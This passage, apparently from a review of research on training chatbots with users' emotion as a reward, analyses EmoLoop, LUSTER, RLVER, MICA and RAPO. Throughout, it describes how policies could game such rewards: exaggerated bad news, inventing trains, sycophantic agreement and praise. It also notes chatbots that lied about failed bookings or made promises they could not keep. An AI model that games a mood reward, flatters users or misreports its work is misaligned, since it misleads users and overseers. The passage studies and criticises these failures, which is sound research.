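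Whether the policy could gain more reward by lowering expectations instead depends on what information is used to make the estimate. Heusser and colleagues suggest that another neural network could make it, but they don't specify what information that network should have. The following cases are deductions from their formula, with invented numbers.

Suppose first that the estimator's only input is the conversation before the reply. If the last bus has gone, the estimate can't allow for that bad news. The policy can't change the estimate for its current reply, but it can influence the next one. It might say, "This could be bad news, let me check," which lowers the user's valence by 0.3 when the estimator predicted no change. It then reports that the bus is running, and the valence recovers by 0.3. An accurate estimator predicts this recovery, so the second reply earns nothing and the policy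 loses 0.3 overall. But a less accurate estimator might respond to the warning by predicting a further fall of 0.4. The second reply then earns 0.7, and the policy gains 0.4 overall.

If the estimator also takes the reply as input, it can account for bad news, but the policy can then increase its reward by wording replies so that the estimator predicts a larger fall in mood. For example, "Terrible news, I'm afraid: your bus is two minutes late" might lead the estimator to predict that valence will fall by 0.6. If it falls by only 0.1, the reply earns 0.5. Retraining the estimator on such conversations would remove this advantage. But a perfectly accurate estimator would also predict the benefit of a tactful reply, so every reply would earn zero on average and the policy would learn nothing.

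A better arrangement gives the estimator the facts but not the wording. A booking system makes this easy because it stores the database search result separately from the reply. The policy would still be rewarded for tact but not for melodrama. It could still make the facts look worse by searching for the wrong day, finding nothing, and then announcing a bus after all. A task reward makes this less attractive because it penalizes the extra turn and any failure to get the user the right bus.

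### A reward that never pays for an extra turn

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, anticipated that a chatbot could game a mood reward by prolonging a pleasant conversation. Their system, EmoLoop, helps with requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. One part recognises the user's emotion, a policy chooses what to say and which tone to use (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative), and another part turns these choices into a sentence.

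For the reward, satisfaction counts as +1, dissatisfaction and abuse as −1, and everything else as 0. Feelings that the system didn't cause therefore count as neutral, such as excitement about a holiday or fear after a crime. If $c(e)$ is the value of emotion $e$, the emotion reward is

$$r_{\text{emo}} = \beta c(e) - \beta$$

with $\beta = 2$. A satisfied user is thus worth 0, a neutral one −2 and a dissatisfied one −4. The task reward adds −1 for each turn before the last, 80 for success and −40 for failure.

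Without the subtraction, each turn with a satisfied user would add 1 to the reward instead of taking 1 away, so the policy could raise its total by prolonging the conversation. Subtracting a constant can't change the ranking of replies to the same message, but it can change whether another turn raises the total. The weights also make task success count for more than satisfaction. Over 15 turns, a user who is satisfied throughout adds 60 points more than one who is dissatisfied throughout, while success adds 120 points more than failure.

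Feng and colleagues trained the policy on 15,000 conversations with a simulated user. They compared it with SimpleLoop, a similar system that neither recognises nor expresses emotion and has a reward that depends only on the task. They also compared EmoLLAMA, a language model that handles emotion but learned only by imitating human operators, with its unemotional counterpart. Forty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then tried the systems and reported whether they had got what they needed and how they felt.

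| | Success, simulated user | Sentiment, simulated user (−1 to 1) | Success, reported by people | Sentiment, reported by people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoop | 55.6% | 0.337 | 79.8% | 3.85 |
| EmoLoop | 53.1% | 0.405 | 91.7% | 4.15 |
| SimpleLLAMA | 33.0% | 0.214 | 81.9% | 3.97 |
| EmoLLAMA | 34.2% | 0.250 | 89.4% | 4.16 |

People felt significantly better after using the emotional systems. This is stronger evidence than the HappyBot and CheerBots studies provide, because the raters had taken part in the conversations themselves. The raters also reported significantly more success with the emotional systems. But when a program checked the outcome of conversations with the simulated user, EmoLoop was no more successful than SimpleLoop. EmoLoop may have coped better with real people than with the simulator, or people may have been more willing to say that a friendlier system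 had done its job. Asking users is a weaker check than using a program, particularly since some of the chatbots in later training experiments lied about a failed booking.

The emotion reward may account for only part of the better mood. EmoLLAMA improved people's mood without any reward training. In the simulator, training on the task reward alone raised SimpleLoop's sentiment score from 0.244 to 0.337, because a system that gets things right annoys its users less. Training on both rewards raised EmoLoop's score from 0.273 to 0.405. When Feng and colleagues gave the system emotion recognition and the emotion reward but no control over the emotional tone of its replies, its score reached only 0.354, not significantly better than SimpleLoop's.

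Reward training also changed how EmoLoop expressed emotion. Before it, the policy imitated the human operators in its training data. Afterwards it was enthusiastic and appreciative more often, and compassionate and apologetic less often. The CheerBots policy had similarly shifted towards joy and pride. This may be harmless when a user is booking a hotel, but a user who has lost a passport might prefer compassion. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state", even though they trained it to produce positive emotions.

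### Comparing six replies to the same request

Feng and colleagues built their 2025 system, LUSTER, using the emotion advantage, which compares the simulated user's reactions to alternative replies. LUSTER is a single language model with 3.8 billion parameters. At each turn it recognises the user's emotion, searches the database and then writes six candidate replies.

All six candidate replies follow the same search result. If there is no train, the bad news affects every candidate, and subtracting the average reaction removes the shared part of the disappointment. The average serves as the expected emotion, so there is no separate estimator for the policy to exploit. The policy also can't gain by writing five gloomy replies to make the sixth look good, because the six advantages always add up to zero. For the same reason, a conversation gets no extra reward just for containing more pleasant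 turns.

The formula loses some information about how much better one reply is than the others. If only one of six replies leaves the user satisfied, it scores +2.24 whether the other five all leave the user neutral or all leave them dissatisfied, although the gap is much bigger in the second case. A candidate can also misreport the shared search result, and inventing a train may well please the simulated user more than honestly saying there isn't one.

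The second part of the reward is meant to keep the system useful:

$$R_t = r_t + 0.1\,A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the emotion advantage and $A_t$ estimates how much better the reply is for the task than an average reply at that point. The estimate comes from models trained on rewards of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. A reply that turned certain failure into certain success would add about 12 points, far more than the largest possible emotion advantage. But the model that scores replies receives only the kinds of detail a reply contains, such as a departure time, and not the details themselves, so it can't distinguish a real train from an invented one at the time of scoring.

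Feng and colleagues tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. Concept errors are details that are missing from the reply or invented.

| | Task success | Sentiment | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handling of emotion, no reward training | 47.2% | 0.298 | 1.73% |
| Recognises and expresses emotion, no reward training | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Trained on the emotion advantage | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
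| Trained on the task reward | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Trained on both | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

Training on the emotion advantage alone improved mood the most and also improved task success. Adding it to the task reward made little difference, and sentiment was slightly lower than with the task reward alone. Both versions trained on the emotion advantage made more concept errors. The increases were small, but they are consistent with some pleasing replies being less accurate.

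Feng and colleagues then asked paid workers to complete tasks with three of the systems, and kept between 86 and 99 valid ratings for each. With the full LUSTER, 90.9% reported success and the average sentiment was 4.22 out of 5. The figures were 87.8% and 4.05 for the version without emotion or reward training, and 82.6% and 3.86 for EmoLoop. LUSTER's lead over EmoLoop is statistically significant. Its three-point lead in success over the version without that training could easily be due to chance with so few ratings, and the two versions differ in several ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the emotion reward. EmoLoop's average sentiment had been 4.15 in the 2024 trial, which suggests that ratings from different trials are not comparable.

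LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of the logged conversations, compared with 53.1% for the untrained version, and it apologised and corrected itself slightly more often. Clarification was useful because the workers wrote much less than the simulated user did, sometimes opening with a single word such as "Train." LUSTER also ended 22.2% of conversations warmly, compared with 10.2% for the untrained version. Since people rated their mood right after the conversation, a warm goodbye may have raised the score without making the booking any better. The extra questions weren't always welcome. When one user who already had the information wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER replied by asking what day they would like to travel.

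## RLVER: training on a simulated user's emotion score

When someone wants to talk about a quarrel or a bad day at work, a program has no completed task, such as a booking, to check. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, therefore used a simulated user's emotion as the whole reward. A language model played an upset user and reported an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the chatbot was trained to make that score as high as possible by the end of each conversation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations with the same main results.

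### The simulated user

The user simulator came from SAGE, a framework that the same group had built a few months earlier to test chatbots by having them console invented people (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Sentient Agent as a Judge*). A language model writes each person from a few personality traits, an age and three sentences that the person might say to friends. It then writes the person's trouble: what happened, who was involved, what they have already tried and where things stand. Each person also has an intention that is hidden from the chatbot. Finally, the model writes rules for which kinds of reply will please or upset this person, given that intention.

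After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works through a fixed series of questions: what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the person's purpose and hidden intention, what the person is thinking, and how they feel about the reply. It uses the answers to produce a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the emotion score. A second step uses the new score and the simulated thoughts to write the person's next message. Below 40, the person's answers turn negative, and at 100 the person thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. If the score falls very low, the person leaves the conversation.

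The simulator's instructions define the score as a blend of emotion and participation, meaning whether the person enjoys the current conversation and wants to take part in it. The score therefore doesn't quite measure mood. For example, someone whose marriage has just ended could reach 100 without feeling any better about the marriage.

For RLVER, Wang and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios with eight hidden intentions.

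| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and growth | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy instead of simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone to listen attentively | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 | 15 |
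| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 | 13 |

A reply's score depends heavily on this intention. If the job-seeker with three rejections wants to hear that she isn't at fault, Reply B gives her that by blaming the employers. If she wants a critical analysis, Reply A should score better because it offers to look through her application. So the reward doesn't always favour flattery. But about a quarter of the training users want agreement or praise, and none of the simulator's questions is about whether a reply is true or would help after the conversation. A chatbot that gently told one of the 66 users who feel blameless that they shared the blame would probably lose points, even if the written scenario made it clear that they did.

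### How good is the simulator?

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the default simulator. In their most informative check, four annotators received the same information as the simulator for 100 moments in conversations and judged whether the user's score should rise or fall. The simulator matched an annotator's answer 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators matched one another 78.5% of the time. The simulator did well on the direction of the change, but the check didn't test the size. The annotators were also judging how an invented person, whose hidden intention they knew, ought to feel.

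Zhang and colleagues also report a better-known but weaker piece of evidence, a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. Psychologists use this questionnaire to assess the relationship between a counsellor and a client. Here DeepSeek-V3 filled it in instead of a client, after reading the thoughts it had written for the simulated user while working out the score. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the model's judgements are consistent with one another.

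Zhang and colleagues also replaced the simulator with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The rankings of ten chatbots correlated at 0.84 or higher, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model plays the user. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't simply give high scores to its own style either, since it averaged only 37.6 points and came twelfth out of 18 when it played both the chatbot and the user. These results are reassuring for a benchmark, but none of the 18 chatbots had trained against the simulator.

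### From benchmark to reward

Wang and colleagues turned the benchmark into a training environment. If $e_0$ is the user's starting score, $\Delta_t$ the change after reply $t$, and $e_T$ the score at the end, the reward for the conversation is

$$R = \frac{e_T}{100} = \frac{1}{100}\left(e_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right)$$

as long as the score stays within its limits. This is a level reward, but it ranks conversations that start from the same score just as an emotion-change reward would. Because only the final score counts, chatting with a user who is already content earns nothing extra, unlike in Shi and Yu's bus system. The drawback is that every reply in a conversation shares one number, including any reply that made matters worse, a problem that the later methods MICA and RAPO address by crediting individual turns.

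The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. Its instructions were to improve a friend's mood or make their relationship closer. Conversations ran for up to ten turns, or eight according to the appendix, and ended early if the emotion score reached zero.

Wang and colleagues tried two training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. GRPO ran four conversations for each scenario and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. They say their GRPO updates did not use the KL penalty that Jaques and colleagues had found necessary. With each algorithm, they trained one version that answered directly and one that first wrote out its thoughts about the user. The second version scored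 zero for any reply without properly marked thoughts.

The "VER" in RLVER stands for "verifiable emotion rewards". "Verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program can verify an answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code. An emotion score has no known solution, but Wang and colleagues call it verifiable because it follows from reasoning steps that the simulator writes down, based on the person's character, situation and goals. A reader can inspect those steps to see why a reply gained 6 points. This makes the reward easier to examine than a bare number from a predictor such as HappyBot's, although the reward still doesn't measure anyone's actual feelings.

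A policy could still game these scores, although Wang and colleagues also argue that they avoid the reward hacking that affects neural reward models. DeepSeek-V3, which produces both the reasoning and the score, is itself a neural network, and a policy could learn which phrases lead to a high score. Reading the reasoning would help a developer notice this.

### What the training achieved

Training greatly raised the score. The table compares the trained versions with the starting model and two much larger commercial chatbots. Failures are conversations that ended with a score below 10. The last column covers everyday conversations, which the training did not include.

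| | Support score | Failures | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct answers | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking first | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct answers | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking first | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o at consoling simulated users. It also improved in everyday conversation but remained almost 19 points behind GPT-4o. Only part of what it learned therefore carried over beyond the kind of user it had practised on.

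Training did little harm to the chatbot's other abilities. The best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. Its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

Wang and colleagues expected that training on a more demanding simulated user would produce a better model. They wrote a harsher simulated user that never revealed its hidden intention and responded well only to replies that addressed it. On a fixed set of replies, the harsher user's emotion score rose 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. They then trained models with PPO on each simulated user and tested every model on both.

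| Trained with | Style | Standard test | Harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard user | Thinking first | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsher user | Thinking first | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user | Direct answers | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harsher user | Direct answers | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The models trained on the harsher user did worse even when tested on that same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that an untrained chatbot so rarely pleases a strict user that it gets too little reward to learn from. According to the appendix, the standard user may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses what they wanted. A model can then earn reward without working out what the user needs, and the best model did lose about 20 points when users were harder to please. But it still beat the models trained on the harsher user by a wide margin, which suggests that it had learned more than how to exploit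 the standard user's leniency.

### Empathy, or what the simulator likes?

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each of the chatbot's replies at successive stages of training. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common. In the best version, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on the paper's scale, while advice stayed below 1.1 in every version. On a separate scale for overall style, from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the starting model was well below zero and the best version reached +4.08.

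Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward steered the chatbot towards "genuine empathy", and they have some evidence beyond the frequencies. At the start of training, giving advice lowered the user's score by about 4 points on average. By the end, advice raised the score in the best version, though the chatbot gave it no more often, so it may have learned when advice is welcome. Ratings of the conversations by a language-model judge also improved on all five skills assessed, including the quality of suggestions. The version that answered directly scored highest on suggestions, with 3.77 out of 5, and the version that thought first scored highest on empathy and insight.

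The other explanation is that the chatbot learned what DeepSeek-V3 rewards when it plays an upset user. Besides understanding, the label "deep empathy" covers telling the user that one agrees with them and sharing a story of one's own. A chatbot that says "If it were me, I'd be furious too" counts as empathetic, although it has no experience to share and may have no grounds to agree. A fair amount of the eightfold increase could therefore be sycophancy, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much came from each kind of reply.

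Half of the training users wanted guidance, analysis or advice, so a chatbot that read their needs accurately might have been expected to analyse and advise more, but both strategies stayed rare. The chatbot may still have read users accurately, since upset people often need to feel heard before they want a plan, and eight turns leave little time for one. A lenient simulator in which every type of user rewards encouragement would produce the same pattern.

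Wang and colleagues also observe that models trained without the thinking step tend to settle on safe, generic lines such as "You're not alone." The two versions trained this way still scored 61.7 and 68.3, up from 13.3. They may have done other things well, but the simulator gave high scores to conversations that their developers found formulaic.

The sample conversations in the appendix show this ambiguity. A user says that their boss cut them off in a meeting and called their idea lacking in depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel the other person's support. The best version of the chatbot writes in its thoughts that the user craves "direct, sincere encouragement", and then praises the user's courage, professional judgement and leadership. Part of this praise is fair, because speaking up in a hostile meeting takes courage. But the chatbot never asks what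 the idea was, so it can't know whether the user's judgement was sound. It does suggest talking to the boss, presenting the idea again or rethinking the approach.

The version that answers directly responds differently to the same user, proposing that they write the idea down, go over it together and fix whatever is confusing. Doing so might reveal whether the boss was right. The user keeps hinting that plain encouragement would feel better. This chatbot also offers to "grab a bite later" and promises to clap the loudest at the next presentation, though it can do neither. Its instructions told it to act as a friend, and nothing in the reward discourages such promises.

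Wang and colleagues tested for one form of reward hacking by tracking the length of replies during training, since language-model judges often prefer long answers. The GRPO-trained version that thought before replying gave shorter replies than its counterpart for most of the training. The best PPO version's replies grew longer only after its scores were already high. This is decent evidence that padding wasn't the main source of the gain. It is little evidence against flattery, because a flattering reply can be as short as "You did nothing wrong."

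### One simulator for training and testing

DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user in both training and testing, and no analysis of strategies can resolve the problem this creates. A reply can raise the emotion score because most people in that situation would like it, or because DeepSeek-V3 scores that kind of reply higher than most people would. Training reinforces both kinds of reply, and a test with the same simulator counts both as success. The test scenarios are new, but they were generated the same way and contain the same eight intentions. The harsher simulator also runs on DeepSeek-V3.

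Zhang and colleagues found that simulators agree with each other, but this doesn't remove the worry. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 may rank ordinary chatbots alike and still give different scores to a chatbot trained over thousands of conversations to raise DeepSeek-V3's emotion score. Wang and colleagues could have tested their trained models with GPT-4o or Gemini in the user's role, since the earlier work had already used both. A large drop in score would have suggested that the models had learned habits that work on only one simulator. The 2025 paper contains no such comparison, and no people took part in its tests.

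In a Stanford University experiment, training on a judge's scores steadily raised those scores but made people less likely to prefer the model's writing to a human's. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A language model judged how well each line matched the meaning and information of what the person had really said, and its score was the reward. Two annotators then compared model-written lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line in 36.5% of comparisons, but never preferred a line from the models trained on the judge's scores. Those models had become wordy and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations.

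Gandhi and colleagues' experiment did not use an emotion reward, and its judge had only 3 billion parameters, so the judge was probably much easier to fool than DeepSeek-V3. Still, models that thought before answering reached higher judge scores and became even worse at predicting real human lines. Thinking helped them pursue a flawed reward. The higher scores of RLVER's thinking versions could therefore reflect deeper empathy, a better grasp of what the simulator rewards, or both.

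### A later study with other judges

Some of the missing tests arrived in August 2026 from a group at Alibaba Cloud and two Chinese universities. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, kept the emotion reward and changed which simulated users the chatbot practises on. They gave the users 24 manners, which combine three levels of openness, two of emotional intensity and four of trust. For each hidden intention and manner, a controller estimates the share $p$ of conversations that end above a set emotion score. It then gives priority to the combinations with a high value of

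$$B = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A kind of user has a value of 1 if the chatbot satisfies them half the time, 0.2 if it satisfies them 90% of the time, and 0 if it never does. The value of 0 fits the lesson from RLVER's harsher simulator, that a chatbot learns little from a user it never satisfies. The controller adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried and keeps some practice for all of them. The method is called "dual-loop" because one loop improves the chatbot while the other updates its schedule of users.

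For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, with an emotion reward and evenly distributed practice. They label this version RLVER, but it is their own rerun, not Tencent's model. They tested all versions on SAGE and with judges that had no part in the training. One of these tests, ESC-Eval, uses a separate simulator and scoring model for emotional support. In another, EIBench, the evaluator was Qwen3-Max, another Alibaba model. Three people also rated conversations from 100 scenarios without knowing which system had produced them.

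| | SAGE (0 to 100) | ESC-Eval (0 to 4) | EIBench | Human rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.87 | 2.39 | −22.40 | 2.3 |
| RLVER rerun | 72.01 | 2.49 | −9.79 | 3.0 |
| Dual-loop training | 79.24 | 2.55 | −7.55 | 3.5 |

The human ratings are the best evidence so far that this kind of reward improves more than the simulator's score. The RLVER rerun gained 0.7 points on a scale that covered empathy, relevance, helpfulness and coherence, and the raters agreed fairly well. But as in the HappyBot and CheerBots studies, the raters only read the conversations, and the users in them were invented.

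Gains were smaller or less even under the other judges. On ESC-Eval, the rerun improved by only 0.10. Its EIBench total rose clearly, but its score for emotional support, the category closest to its training, was still −34.27, up from −43.30. On a test that compares a chatbot's choice of strategy with that of human supporters, its accuracy fell slightly, from 17.58% to 16.72%. The 18-point gain on SAGE therefore overstates the improvement under other judges, but the improvement didn't disappear when the judge changed.

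Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference between the systems with one simulated user, a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner belittles her work. Her hidden need is for recognition as an artist and help thinking about what she expects from the relationship. Her emotion score starts at 40. The starting model gives broad relationship advice, and her score ends at 45. The RLVER rerun takes her side against her partner. When she demands that it admit he is self-absorbed, it tells her, "You are right. He ignored you by choice," and calls him a waste of her. Her score ends at 10. The dual-loop chatbot talks about the effort she puts into her pictures and how unrecognised it feels, and her score reaches 98.

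One conversation, picked by the developers of a competing method, proves little about RLVER. The chatbots also answered different messages, because the simulated user reacted differently to each chatbot from early on. If the rerun kept SAGE's limit of 10 points per reply, the score took at least three replies to fall from 40 to 10, so the hostile line can't account for the whole drop.

The example is more useful as evidence about the simulator, which lowered the score when a chatbot told the user what she had asked to hear. An emotion reward can therefore discourage sycophancy without a separate penalty for mirroring the user, at least when the user's hidden need isn't agreement. The same "You are right" might well have raised the score with one of the 66 training users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Both chatbots learned from the same kind of reward, so if the dual-loop version's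 better answer is typical, it came from practising on a different mix of users.

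## MICA and RAPO: crediting each turn for the change it causes

RLVER gives every reply in a conversation the same reward, the user's emotion score at the end. Suppose a simulated job-seeker talks to the chatbot twice. In one conversation, four replies change her score by +10, +10, −15 and +10. In the other, four replies add 2 points each. Her score rises more in the first conversation, by 15 points rather than 8, so training makes all four of its replies more likely, including the one that lowered her score by 15.

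Training can still reveal that this reply was a mistake, because similar replies will appear in other conversations alongside better or worse ones. But if ten replies each change the score by independent amounts of similar size, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the final score. Judging a reply by that score then takes roughly ten times as many conversations as judging it by its own effect.

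One remedy is to compare several replies to the same message, as the booking system LUSTER does. But following every reply to the end of the conversation is impractical, since four replies at each of 15 turns make over a billion conversations. MICA instead runs a few whole conversations and scores the change at each turn. RAPO, a method for emotional support dialogue, takes one turn at a time and compares the simulated user's reactions to four replies.

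### MICA: the distance to a user whose needs are met

*MICA*, from the company NatureSelect and three Chinese universities, trains chatbots in an environment adapted from *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy in long conversations. One language model plays the user and another acts as judge. Before the conversation, the judge records how much the user needs three things: understanding of their situation, emotional comfort, and encouragement to act. After each reply, the judge marks progress or regress on each.

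These needs are coordinates $(x, y, z)$. A helpful reply adds points, so an unmet need is a negative number, and zero on all three means that the user has what they need. The reward is the fall in the distance to zero:

$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

Say the job-seeker starts at (−4, −12, −6), a distance of 14. She mostly needs comfort. A reply that gains three points of comfort reduces the distance to 11.5 and earns a reward of 2.5. A reply that gains three points of understanding reduces it only to 13.5 and earns 0.5. The formula also limits the reward for comfort. Once any need reaches zero, further points increase the distance, and the chatbot loses reward.

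*MICA* also tested a reward for the distance itself, rather than the change in it, on the model Qwen3-8B. When training compared turns from anywhere in the conversation, the model trained with this level reward scored 18.2 on EMPA, compared with 38.5 for the change reward and 13.3 for the untrained model. The level reward had credited late replies mainly because the user was already better by then. When training compared only replies at the same turn, the scores were closer, at 31.5 for the level reward and 34.0 for the change reward. Much of the change reward's advantage therefore came from removing the effect of the turn number, which a developer can also do in other ways.

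Some replies help only later. Asking the job-seeker what the rejection letters said may sting, but it could lead to useful advice. *MICA* therefore also gives each reply a return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

Training runs four conversations for each scenario. It compares a reply's return with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations, and the reply's immediate reward with the rewards for every turn in all four conversations. The average of the two comparisons determines how strongly to reinforce the reply.

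Half of the signal therefore still counts only the immediate change. For example, the question about the letters might lower the user's mood by 10 points and the next turn raise it by 30, while a pleasantry and the turn after it might each raise it by 5. Without the rescaling used in the comparisons, the question has the better return, 18.5 against 9.75. After averaging with the immediate changes, however, the question scores only 4.25 and the pleasantry 7.4. The mixture did better than either half alone in *MICA*'s tests, but training on it gives a policy some incentive to avoid useful discomfort.

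### What per-turn credit gained

The baselines in *MICA* allow an unusually clean comparison because all the trained versions used the same per-turn scores and the same number of conversations. The version trained with GRPO received only the sum of the changes, which equals the improvement over the whole conversation. Another, trained with the REINFORCE++ algorithm, received the change at each turn but no return. The table shows their scores on EMPA.

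| Starting model | Untrained | Sum of changes | Change at each turn | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA improved three of the four models more than three times as much as training on the sum did. For Qwen3-8B, training on the sum alone achieved most of MICA's gain. The returns helped partly by making results more consistent. In five further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 test scenarios when trained without the returns. The equal mixture raised the average to 9.0 and reduced the spread between runs from 2.55 to 0.71.

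These tests avoid one weakness of RLVER's by using different models for training and testing. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both the user and the judge in training, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played both in the test. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. But every judge applied the same scheme of three needs, and no people took part. On EQ-Bench, an emotional intelligence test with a different scoring scheme, MICA improved the four models by only 1.3 to 4.2 points.

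A sample conversation suggests that the judge is lenient. A user has finally learned to parallel park, and the trained chatbot praises her for twelve turns. It tells her three times, in nearly the same words, that she didn't "suddenly" become better or stronger. When she says that a promotion and a car of her own now seem within reach, it replies that it completely believes in her. The judge gives eleven of the twelve replies the same mark, one point on each need. *EMPA* tracks progress over many turns partly to expose repetitive soothing, but the judge did not penalize the repetition here.

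### RAPO: learning from reactions and critiques

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to rewards based on experts' checklists. A chatbot that keeps saying "That must be really hard" can score well on a checklist for empathy and still leave the user unmoved. Their method, RAPO (Reaction Aware Policy Optimization), scores a reply partly by what the user says next.

They start from ESConv, a collection of 1,295 support conversations in which trained annotators played both sides. GPT-4o selects 5,412 of about 13,000 turns for training. Ye and colleagues describe these as the turns that changed the course of the user's emotions. But in the prompt in their appendix, GPT-4o is given the conversation's context and the reply, and is asked to judge whether the reply is worth learning from, not how the user reacted. The selection may therefore depend more on how supportive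 the reply looks than on its effect on the user.

For each selected turn, the policy writes four replies, and a model trained to play people in distress reacts to each one. DeepSeek-R1 then reads all the replies and reactions together, ranks the replies from the user's point of view, scores each from 0 to 1, and writes a critique. Training compares each score with the group's average, much as LUSTER does with emotion labels. Because all four replies answer the same message, they start from the same mood, so the ranking also reflects the change in mood.

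A score doesn't show what was wrong with a reply, so RAPO also trains on the critiques. The policy calculates the probability of each word in the lowest-scoring of the four replies twice, once with the critique and the user's reaction in its input and once without them. If "sorry" has a probability of 0.30 without them and 0.03 with them, training makes the word less likely in that context, so the policy learns to reply as it would if it had already seen the critique and reaction.

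However, the critiques should have little effect under the paper's combined formula. The credit for a word is the reply's score relative to the group, typically around 1 in size, plus 0.001 times the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "sorry", the second term is 0.001 × log(0.03/0.30), or about −0.002. The critiques could have more influence only if the software scales the two terms differently.

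An illustration in the paper shows what a chatbot may learn from users' reactions. A user whose presentation has failed finds "I'm sorry to hear that" robotic, but feels better after "You worked really hard, you're already great!" The chatbot has no information about how hard the user worked, and the user's reaction doesn't show whether the praise was deserved, only that it was welcome.

Ye and colleagues tested RAPO on EmoHarbor, in which GPT-4o plays the user and rates the conversation from 1 to 5. The baselines GRPO and CPO learned from checklists, and CPO compared replies in groups. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

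| | Average of ten ratings | Mood improvement | Human-likeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.10 | 1.21 | 2.45 | 4.04 |
| GRPO | 2.02 | 1.04 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| CPO | 2.15 | 1.25 | 2.47 | 4.08 |
| RAPO without user reactions | 2.18 | 1.28 | 2.46 | 4.01 |
| RAPO | 2.27 | 1.26 | 2.90 | 4.42 |

Adding user reactions raised the average by 0.09, almost entirely because the replies seemed more human and safer. Mood improvement, the rating closest to the method's purpose, didn't rise. With the other two starting models, full RAPO raised it from 1.62 to 1.73 and from 2.00 to 2.05. GPT-5 scored 3.06 without any of this training.

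Three master's students also compared replies in 50 support dialogues. They preferred full RAPO in 46% of cases, preferred the version without reactions in 32%, and called the rest ties. The difference, about 23 dialogues against 16, could easily be due to chance. The evidence that per-turn credit speeds up learning therefore comes mostly from *MICA*. RAPO gives little reason to think that simulated reactions make users feel better than a checklist would.

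Developers can also use per-turn changes in the user's state without training a model on them. *ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus to label the user's state before and after each supporter's reply in 1,106 conversations, then turned recurring patterns into written instructions for a chatbot. With these instructions, Qwen3.6-Plus's score on SAGE, the simulator behind RLVER, rose from 66.4 to 72.1. A developer can read such instructions and delete any that recommend flattery, which is much easier than removing a habit of flattery that a model learned in training.

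### Upsetting the user in order to console them

One of the rewards that Jaques and colleagues tried in 2019 could have paid a chatbot for upsetting a user and then consoling them. Whether a reward for change does so depends on how it adds up. If $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the user's scores over a conversation, the changes sum to

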